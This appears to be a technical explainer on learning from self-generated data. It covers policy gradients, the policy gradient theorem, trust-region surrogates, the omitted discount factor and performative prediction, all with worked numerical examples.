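# Learning from Self-Generated Data: Why Training Changes When the Learner Shapes Its Own Data Distribution

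## Fixed data and self-generated data

Machine learning fits a model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, to data. In supervised learning, the data are inputs paired with correct outputs, such as photographs with labels, and people usually collect them before training starts. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that makes decisions) starts without such a data set. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) describes this as learning by trial and error rather than from a fixed labelled data set.

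An agent that learns this way produces its own training data. Each update can change how the agent behaves, and therefore the situations it encounters and the rewards it receives, which become the data for the next update. A self-induced shift is a change in the training distribution caused by the learner's own updates. Such shifts also occur outside reinforcement learning. If a bank refuses loans on a model's advice, it never finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the next version of the model trains only on records of applicants whose loans were approved.

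### Supervised learning and the unbiased gradient

Suppose that inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ follow some probability distribution $P$. A model with parameters $w$ makes the prediction $h(x;w)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong it is. Training aims for a low expected loss, also known as the expected risk:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x;w),y)\big]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $R(w)$ is just the probability of a mistake. (In practice people train on a smoother loss, because that one has no useful gradient.)

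Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute this average exactly. Stochastic gradient descent gets round the problem by drawing one example or a small batch, computing the gradient of its loss with respect to $w$, and moving $w$ a small step in the opposite direction. The justification takes one line. The parameters occur inside the loss and nowhere else, since $P$ does not contain them. Under mild smoothness conditions the derivative can therefore move inside the average:

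$$\nabla R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\nabla_w\,\ell(h(x;w),y)\big]$$

The gradient on a random example is thus an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, meaning the two are equal on average. If the examples are also independent, their errors tend to cancel, and averaging the gradients of $n$ examples divides the variance by $n$. The function $R$ stays the same throughout training.

Real training sets are finite, which complicates this a little. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes two cases. Drawing examples uniformly, with replacement, from a stored set gives unbiased gradients of the average loss on that set (the empirical risk), while drawing fresh examples from $P$ gives unbiased gradients of the expected risk. The model does not change the stored set or $P$.

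Gradients in supervised learning are still noisy, and the same survey analyses how this noise limits training. For a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, a constant step size quickly brings the expected loss close to its minimum, where the noise stops further progress. Halving the step size halves the bound on the remaining gap but requires about twice as many steps. If the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ counts the updates, so does the expected gap. The guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex, but it shows that noise alone is manageable when the objective is fixed.

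The analysis also covers active learning, in which the current model helps determine which examples come next, provided that the average step still points sufficiently downhill on one fixed objective. So gradient descent can still work when the data depend on the model.

### A game and a language model

In *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a grid game called Multiroom. The agent starts at one end of a chain of up to four rooms and has to reach a goal at the other end as quickly as possible. It can turn, move forward, and open or close doors. Every attempt has a new random layout.

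Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (here, the grid and everything on it) and takes an action $a$ (here, turning, moving or opening a door). The environment then returns a reward and a next state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which has parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability to every action in every state. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, including its rewards.

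The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards with a discount: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows the policy $\pi$ from there on. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give it in a recursive form, which amounts to

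$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r+\gamma\,v_\pi(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1, that nothing else pays anything, and that $\gamma=0.9$. For an agent that stands three moves from the goal and walks straight there, the value is $0.9^2=0.81$, because the reward comes with the third move. For an agent that wanders and takes ten moves from the same square, it is $0.9^9$, or about 0.39.

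Suppose a language model answers mathematics problems, and an automatic checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The state is the problem plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or word fragment), and a rollout is a whole response. Since the reward comes only at the end, we can also treat the entire response as a single action. Each problem is then a bandit, a task in which the learner chooses one of several actions and receives a reward, and no state carries over to the next round. Bandits are the simplest setting in which a learner generates its own data.

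Language models choose tokens with a softmax policy. Each action $a$ has an adjustable score $z_a$, its logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

With three actions and all logits at 0, every action has probability 1/3. If training raises the first logit to 1, the first action's probability rises to 0.58 and the other two fall to 0.21 each, even though their logits are still 0. No probability reaches exactly zero, but an action can become so rare that no practical number of samples will include it.

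Researchers mostly measure how far a policy has moved with the KL divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$. It is zero when the two are the same. If a policy changes from equal probabilities to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the divergence is about 0.12, taking the new policy as $p$ and the old one as $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when one policy almost never takes an action that the other often takes.

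Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from another, such as an earlier version of the agent. The choice affects how much the data distribution changes during training. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Continual Learning* that each improvement of the policy can lead the agent into new parts of the environment, and that off-policy training can make this shift less continuous, with periods in which the distribution stays fixed. Offline training uses data that another policy has already collected, so the distribution is completely static, but the agent cannot explore and may learn a worse policy. Igl and colleagues note that even nominally off-policy algorithms work best on data close to what the current policy would produce.

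Tel Aviv University's lecture slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* adds that a small local change in the policy can make a huge change in the return. For example, an agent might have to pass through three doors to reach the last of four rooms. If it gets through each door with probability 0.1, independently of the others, it reaches the last room in one attempt in a thousand. If that probability rises to 0.2, it succeeds in eight attempts in a thousand, so data from the last room becomes eight times as common.

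### Moving data in an environment that stands still

An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. Multiroom is stationary because its rules never change, and so is a checker with a fixed answer key. Training in such an environment can still be non-stationary. Igl and colleagues distinguish three sources of this non-stationarity for agents that learn both a policy and a neural-network estimate of its value function.

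One is that the learner visits different states as its policy changes. A random policy stays close to the start, so early Multiroom data contain little beyond the first room, and later rooms appear only as the policy improves. Similarly, when a language model starts writing out its working instead of guessing, the problems stay the same, but the model now has to continue half-finished derivations that it hardly ever produced before.

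The true values change as well, because a value function is defined for a particular policy. The square three moves from the goal had a value of 0.39 under the wandering policy and 0.81 under the direct one. A network that had learned the first number perfectly would be wrong as soon as the agent improved. Similarly, if the language model's chance of solving a problem rises from one in ten to six in ten, any estimate of its expected reward on that problem has to rise too.

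The last source is bootstrapping. Many algorithms train the estimate for a state towards the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the current estimate for the next state, instead of waiting for a rollout to finish. The target therefore changes whenever the next state's estimate changes, even under a fixed policy. For example, suppose an agent always walks straight ahead through three squares that are three, two and one moves from the goal, and all estimates start at zero. In the first round of updates, the nearest square has the correct target of 1, but the middle square's target is $0.9\times 0=0$. The middle square's target rises to 0.9 in the second round, and the farthest square gets its correct target of 0.81 only in the third.

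These sources can reinforce one another. In the loop that *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes, a value network fits the states of one rollout, the policy changes, and the agent reaches other states where the network's error is high. Bootstrapping then compounds the error across later rollouts. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) likewise attributes unstable training partly to data and targets that both change "even under fixed environment dynamics". But if the language model trains directly on the checker's verdicts, with no value network, it has no bootstrapped targets that could change. That difference alone may prevent findings about game-playing agents from transferring to it.

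Rollouts also violate the independence assumption. Each step depends on the one before, so a hundred consecutive frames of Multiroom may all show the same room, even if the policy never changes. Self-induced shift, by contrast, fades as the policy settles, which is why Igl and colleagues call it transient. In their experiments, however, it did lasting damage to how well networks generalise.

### Outside drift

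Sometimes the environment itself changes. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) models this outside drift as a sequence of environments, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The first lasts until time $T_0$, the second until $T_1$, and so on. In Multiroom, this would mean that somebody changed the rules halfway through training. For language systems, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) lists changes in user preferences, tool interfaces, and the websites an agent visits.

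In most cases, one can tell whether the learner or something else is changing the data distribution by stopping all updates and continuing to collect data. If the distribution stops changing, the learner was the cause; if it keeps changing, something else is responsible. *Where to Intervene* (2025) describes a method for selecting the actions that matter in a task, and the steps it requires depend on the source of the change. When only the policy changes, the data between two updates count as stationary, so repeating the selection for each batch is enough. When the dynamics or rewards change, the method also needs change-point detection, which looks for the moments when the environment switched.

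From one agent's position, other learners are part of the environment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because the others keep updating. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the environment itself may also change. By the freezing test, all of these changes count as outside drift, except when the opponent is a copy of the agent, as in self-play. Freezing the agent then freezes the opponent too, so the shift counts as self-induced.

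The test works badly where actions have lasting effects. A recommendation system with frozen parameters can keep changing its users' tastes for months, so the data keep changing even though the system is the cause. Verwimp and colleagues allow for environments that change through the agent's actions. Khetarpal and colleagues include such changes in their taxonomy as active changes, separate from passive ones, which are independent of what the agent does. This problem doesn't arise with a game that has fixed rules or a checker that has a fixed answer key.

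### Feedback, sampling or networks

Self-generated data does not explain every difficulty in reinforcement learning. The Berkeley thesis *Learning as a Sampling Problem* treats it as a fundamental difficulty because the data come from the policy that training adjusts, whereas supervised learning has a stationary distribution. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) instead attributes the central difficulty of deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, to bootstrapping with a neural network that changes during training. These difficulties are distinct, since a bandit learner with three logits generates its own data without bootstrapping or a neural network.

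Difficulties in training can come from the feedback between policy and data, from estimating a gradient with a limited number of random samples, or from neural networks. Removing these one at a time helps separate their effects. If a problem persists when the gradient is exact, averaged over every possible action, it can occur without sampling noise. If it persists when a table of logits replaces the network, it can occur without a neural network. If it also appears in a supervised network whose data change on a schedule that the network cannot influence, it can occur without feedback. The simplest starting point is an exact gradient for a table of logits, since any problem there must come from the feedback or from the shape of the objective.

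## The gradient when the data depend on the parameters

Suppose that a model has parameters $\theta$ and trains on examples $z$, and that the distribution of the examples, $D(\theta)$, depends on the parameters as well. The expected loss is then

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]=\sum_z D(z;\theta)\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the data are continuous. Since $\theta$ now occurs in both factors, the product rule gives

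$$\nabla F(\theta)=\sum_z D(z;\theta)\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)+\sum_z \ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla D(z;\theta)$$

The sum with $\nabla\ell$ is already an average over the data. The other sum becomes one too, because the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla D=D\,\nabla\log D$. So

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{loss term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla\log D(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{data term}}$$

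The loss term measures how changing the parameters would change the loss if the data stayed fixed. The data term measures how the loss changes because the new parameters make some examples more common and others rarer.

For example, suppose a forecaster announces a probability $\theta$ that a town will run out of petrol. Drivers react by filling their tanks, and the actual probability of a shortage becomes $\theta/2$. The loss is the squared error: $(1-\theta)^2$ if there is a shortage and $\theta^2$ if there isn't. At a forecast of 0.4, the probability of a shortage is 0.2. The loss term is 0.4, which is positive because the forecast is higher than the actual probability. The data term is 0.1, which is positive because a higher forecast makes a shortage more likely, and the loss is larger with a shortage (0.36) than without one (0.16). The full gradient is 0.5. Someone who retrains on past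 outcomes without accounting for the forecast's effect on them uses only the loss term.

In supervised learning with fixed data, $D$ does not contain $\theta$, so the data term is zero and only the loss term remains. Maximising expected reward is the opposite case. The reward $r(z)$ for a given response does not depend on the parameters, since a checker with a fixed answer key gives the same mark to the same answer whichever model wrote it. The loss term is therefore zero, and the gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

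$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

This is a policy gradient, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's parameters. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples responses from the current policy, averages $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over them, and moves the parameters in the direction of the average.

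This method does not differentiate the reward. The blog post *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* points out that the reward can therefore be a function with no derivative, though the gradients are noisier. A mark of 0 or 1 gives no useful slope for ordinary gradient descent on fixed data, but it works as a reward. The method does need $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which a learner can compute from its own policy, whereas the petrol forecaster has no such formula for the drivers' behaviour.

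Some objectives contain $\theta$ in both places. People who train language models often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write this penalty as $\frac{1}{\eta}$ times the KL divergence from the base model, so the quantity inside the average becomes

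$$r(z)-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)}$$

That does contain $\theta$, so there is a loss term, $-\frac{1}{\eta}\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)]$. But it averages to zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]=\sum_z\nabla\pi_\theta(z)=\nabla\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)=\nabla 1=0$$

So the gradient that Huang and colleagues use has only the data term, with the penalised reward in place of $r$. By the same identity, subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

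### The softmax bandit

For a bandit with a table of logits, one can write out the exact gradient. Let action $j$ have probability $\pi_j$ and reward $r_j$, so that $J=\sum_j\pi_j r_j$. Raising logit $z_i$ raises $\pi_i$ at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and lowers every other $\pi_j$ at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_i\pi_j r_j=\pi_i\Big(r_i-\sum_j\pi_j r_j\Big)=\pi_i(r_i-J)$$

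An action's logit rises if its reward is above the policy's current average and falls if it is below. The size of the change scales with the action's probability, so a rare action's logit changes only slightly, even if that action is the best one.

A policy with probabilities 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 has an average reward of 0.5 when the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore 0 for the most likely action, about $+0.11$ for the best action and about $-0.11$ for the worst. A small step raises the average slightly above 0.5, so the most likely action is now below average and its logit starts to fall. The rewards are fixed, but the gradient changes because it depends on the difference between each reward and the average, which depends on the policy.

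*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding formula for a Markov decision process with a separate logit for each action in each state. The gradient for each logit is proportional to how often the agent visits the state, times $\pi(a|s)$, times the advantage, which is the expected return after taking action $a$ minus the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy.

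### The policy gradient theorem

When a task has several steps, the policy influences the data less directly. The agent controls its actions, but the states it visits also depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which it usually does not know. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that differentiating the expected return directly would seem to require the derivative of the state distribution, which depends on those unknown probabilities.

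The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's terms therefore drop out of the derivative, even though the environment still affects which rollouts occur.

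This version credits every action with the return of the whole rollout, including rewards that came before it. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a more useful form. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to $s$ in a rollout, with a visit after $t$ steps counting as $\gamma^t$. Then

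$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

This is the policy gradient theorem. It contains no $\nabla d^\pi$.

The proof starts from $v_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ and applies the product rule again. One part of the derivative is $g(s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$, the effect of choosing differently in $s$ itself. The other part comes from $\nabla Q^\pi$. Since $Q^\pi$ is the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, and neither rewards nor transitions contain $\theta$, this part is just the discounted derivative of the next state's value:

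$$\nabla v_\pi(s)=g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla v_\pi(s')\big]$$

This has the same form as the recursion for the value function, with $g(s)$ in place of the reward. Unrolling it therefore gives the discounted sum of $g$ over the states the agent visits, which is the theorem.

Suppose an agent has to get through two doors. It gets through the first with probability $x$. If it succeeds, it gets through the second with probability $y$ and earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the expected return is $J=xy$, so $\partial J/\partial x=y$ and $\partial J/\partial y=x$. The theorem gives the same gradients. The agent faces the first door once in every attempt, and getting through it is worth $y$, so the gradient for $x$ is $y$. It reaches the second door in a fraction $x$ of attempts, and getting through it is worth 1, so the gradient for $y$ is $x$.

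Raising $x$ sends the agent to the second door more often. The theorem accounts for this through $Q^\pi$, which is $y$ for getting through the first door because of what can happen afterwards. The gradient therefore includes the policy's effect on later states without requiring the derivative of the state distribution.

However, the formula is exact only at the current $\theta$, because both $d^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ depend on the current policy. After an update, the agent has to estimate them again, and estimating them from a limited number of rollouts adds noise.

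### A fixed surface and moving data

In a fixed environment, expected reward is the same function of $\theta$ throughout training, because each $\theta$ defines one policy and each policy has one expected return. In the two-door task, the surface is $J=xy$ from the first update to the last. Researchers often say that the objective itself changes during reinforcement learning, which is wrong in this case. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), for instance, calls the objective "fundamentally nonstationary" because agents collect new data under a changing policy.

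Only the position on the surface and the data available there change. At $x=0.1$, one attempt in ten reaches the second door, and the gradient for $y$ is 0.1. If the agent improves at the first door until $x=0.9$, the gradient for $y$ becomes 0.9. Someone who watches only the training data sees nine times as many visits to the second door and could easily conclude that the task has changed.

In supervised learning, the same examples can be used to estimate the gradient anywhere on the surface, but rollouts from an old policy are mainly useful near that policy. Algorithms therefore often build a surrogate objective, a loss computed on rollouts already collected that stands in for $J$ near the policy that collected them. Each new batch of rollouts gives a new surrogate.

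In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm, the agent collects a batch of data, trains on it for a fixed number of updates and then collects another. Ellis and colleagues treat each batch as a different supervised learning problem. This matters in practice because optimisers carry information over from one problem to the next. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. Ellis and colleagues calculate that, after a sudden and very large increase in gradients, Adam's usual settings make the next step about three times as large as intended.

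A value network's objective changes during training, and drift outside the learner can change the expected-reward surface. Neither happens in the two-door example or when a language model trains directly on a fixed checker's results.

A fixed surface can still be difficult to climb. Agarwal and colleagues prove that expected return is not always concave in the policy's parameters, even when those parameters are the action probabilities themselves. In the two-door example, the return is 0 at $x=y=0$ and 1 at $x=y=1$. If the surface were concave, the return at the midpoint would be at least 0.5, but it is 0.25.

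### Predicting a new policy's return from old rollouts

How far can an agent move before its old rollouts become misleading? Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove an identity that answers this, now known as the performance difference lemma. Write $A_\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-v_\pi(s)$ for the advantage under the old policy $\pi$. For any new policy $\tilde\pi$,

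$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\sum_s d^{\tilde\pi}(s)\sum_a\tilde\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

The improvement is the old policy's advantage function summed over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. The old rollouts can provide the advantages, but they can't directly provide the state distribution $d^{\tilde\pi}$, because the new policy hasn't run yet.

The usual surrogate uses the old visits instead:

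$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi)=J(\pi)+\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\sum_a\tilde\pi(a|s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced the algorithm of that name (TRPO), notes that this means "ignoring changes in state visitation density".

Let the old policy have $x=y=0.1$, so that $J=0.01$, and let the new one have $x=y=0.9$. At the first door, the old policy's expected return is 0.01. Getting through raises it to 0.1, an advantage of 0.09, and failing lowers it to 0, an advantage of $-0.01$. Under the new policy, the average advantage at this door is $0.9\times0.09-0.1\times0.01=0.08$. At the second door, the advantages are 0.9 for success and $-0.1$ for failure, which average 0.80 under the new policy.

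The old policy reached the second door in one attempt out of ten, so the surrogate predicts a return of $0.01+0.08+0.1\times0.80=0.17$. The new policy reaches that door in nine attempts out of ten, so its true return is $0.01+0.08+0.9\times0.80=0.81$. The advantages were exact, so the whole error comes from using the old policy's visit frequency.

The surrogate is much more accurate for shorter steps. The last column gives the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities at either door, with the old policy as $p$.

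| New $x$ and $y$ | Surrogate's prediction | True return | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.0121 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 1.76 |

The surrogate is too pessimistic here because both probabilities rise together, but it can also be too optimistic. Suppose the old policy has $x=y=0.5$, so that $J=0.25$, and an update raises $x$ to 0.9 but lowers $y$ to 0.2, as might happen if one network controls the agent at both doors. The surrogate predicts an improvement to 0.30, but the true return falls to 0.18 because more of the agent's attempts now reach the door where it has become worse.

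Kakade and Langford deal with this by mixing the policies. At every step, the agent follows a proposed policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. Until it first follows $\pi'$, it visits states exactly as the old policy would, so a small $\alpha$ keeps the old visits nearly correct. They prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

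where $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the proposed actions over the states that the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of that advantage in any single state. The subtracted part is the possible cost of the change in visits. If $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ guarantees an improvement.

In the two-door example, mixing the 0.1 and 0.9 policies with weight $\alpha$ on the 0.9 policy gives $x=y=0.1+0.8\alpha$ and a return of $0.01+0.16\alpha+0.64\alpha^2$. The surrogate omits only the $\alpha^2$ term, which is negligible at $\alpha=0.01$ but makes up most of the return at $\alpha=1$.

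A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy, so that the surrogate still approximates the true return well. The theory behind TRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) restates it, guarantees that the true return is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. This lower bound equals the true return at the old policy, so a new policy that raises the bound also raises the return.

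The practical algorithm uses the average divergence over the sampled states rather than the largest. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how it maximises the surrogate while keeping the divergence below a limit $\delta$. Using the average weakens the guarantee, because the policy can change a lot in a rarely visited state without affecting the average much. If the limit is instead 0.01 at each door, both probabilities can rise from 0.1 to just under 0.15, where the surrogate predicts a return of about 0.020 and the true return is about 0.022. The agent then collects new rollouts and starts again.

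Small parameter updates keep old data relevant only if the policy changes smoothly with the parameters. Sutton and colleagues contrast policy gradients with methods that always choose the action with the highest estimated value. In those methods, an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can change the chosen action and all the states that follow.

This problem doesn't occur in a bandit, because there are no later states. The surrogate with exact advantages equals the true return for every new policy, however far it is from the old one. The same holds for a language model if we treat each response as a single action and the mix of problems stays fixed. In practice the agent has to estimate the surrogate from old samples, which requires importance weights and, in PPO, clipping.

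### The missing discount factor

The policy gradient theorem, as Sutton and colleagues proved it, applies the discount twice. It reduces the value of later rewards inside $Q^\pi$, and it gives later states less weight through the factor $\gamma^t$ in $d^\pi$. Many popular implementations keep the first discount but drop the second. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^t$ would reduce the weight of step 500 to less than one per cent, so the agent would learn very little from the later parts of a long rollout.

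Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has the same structure as the two doors. With a discount of $\gamma=0.9$, the objective is $0.9xy$, so its gradient is $0.9y$ for $x$ and $0.9x$ for $y$. The common update is $0.9y$ for $x$ but $x$ for $y$.

No surface has these slopes, because a walk around a square would return to its starting point at a different height. From $x=y=0$, raising $x$ to 1 gains nothing, since $y$ is 0. Raising $y$ to 1 then gains 1, lowering $x$ back to 0 loses 0.9, and lowering $y$ back to 0 loses nothing, so the walk ends 0.1 higher than it began. Nota and Thomas give the general argument with logits and cross-derivatives. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) attributes the fault to the same issue as before, that without the outer factor the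 update does not properly account for how changes to the policy change the state distribution.

The consequences can be severe, at least in constructed cases. In another example by Nota and Thomas, $\gamma$ is 0 and one parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state. One action is better in the long run because it eventually leads to a reward of 100. Its immediate reward is also higher than the other action's in the starting state, but in the next state it is lower by twice that margin. The correct gradient gives the next state zero weight, so following it makes the better action more likely. The common update weights both states equally, so it drives the policy towards always taking the worse action. The total return approaches $-99$, when $+99$ was possible, and the discounted return also approaches its minimum. This happens even with exact expected updates, which have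 no sampling noise.

Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including TRPO and PPO, omit the outer factor, and that only one of the eight original papers acknowledges it. Some of the algorithms also change the sampling or the objective, so not all eight follow the faulty update exactly. A surrogate built on one fixed batch is still an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the common update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what people want to maximise. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that these methods work well in practice and regard the reason as an open question. The two updates are identical when there is no discount or only one step per episode, so the objection does not apply to a language model that receives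 one undiscounted reward per response.

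## Retraining on data the model has changed

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, and the bank responds with a high interest rate. The higher payments make a default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the default it predicted. Whenever the bank notices that its data have shifted, it usually retrains the model on recent loans and deploys the new version. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and analyze what happens when the model is retrained repeatedly.

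The distribution map is the function that takes a model's parameters $\theta$ to its data distribution $D(\theta)$. The map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. Any shift in the data therefore comes from a change in the model, and the expected loss $F(\theta)$ of a model on its own data is a fixed function of $\theta$.

Retraining doesn't descend this surface directly. In its idealised form, called repeated risk minimisation, each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

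$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, meaning it is the best model for the data it has induced. A model is performatively optimal if it minimises $F$, meaning it has the lowest possible loss when its effect on the data is included. The two differ because retraining uses only the loss term of the gradient.

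### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that carries a mark $X$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta X$, and the actual probability is

$$\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$$

Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the coin follows the prediction. The loss is the squared error. Let $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$.

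A model with $\theta=0$ always predicts one half and causes no feedback, so training on its data gives $\theta=0.2$. Someone who ignored feedback would stop there. But once that model is in use, a coin marked $+1$ lands heads with probability 0.74 instead of 0.7, and retraining gives 0.24. The next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, converging to the only stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$, which is below the optimum, $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)\approx 0.333$.

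| $\theta$ | Predicted heads for $X=1$ | Actual probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (feedback ignored) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

At 0.25 the loss term of the gradient is zero, because the prediction matches the coin. The data term is $-0.1$, so raising $\theta$ would still lower the loss.

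The optimal model predicts the coin's probability less accurately than the stable one. It predicts 0.833 when the truth is 0.767, which adds 0.0044 to its loss. But it also makes the coin more lopsided, which lowers the unavoidable part of the loss from 0.1875 to 0.1789. Its total loss is lower than the stable model's only because it makes the coin easier to predict. A bank could lower its prediction error in the same way, by charging rates so high that its risky customers almost always default.

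### When retraining settles

Retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response with the earth mover's distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. A distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for all $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

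The theorem also puts two conditions on the loss. It must be $\beta$-smooth, so that moving either the parameters or a data point by some distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$ times that distance. And it must be $\gamma$-strongly convex, so that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique performatively stable point $\theta_{PS}$, and

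$$\|\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\|\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|$$

If two models are a distance $d$ apart, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the gradient of a strongly convex loss changes by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance, the two retrained models are at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, every round of retraining brings them closer together. In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the distance to the stable point shrinks to a fifth of its previous value each round.

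Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges this slowly on some problems, so no better rate holds under the same assumptions. Under related assumptions, they also show that training on an equal mix of the last two rounds' data can converge with somewhat stronger feedback. The ratio corresponding to $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ can be as high as about 1.15 instead of 1.

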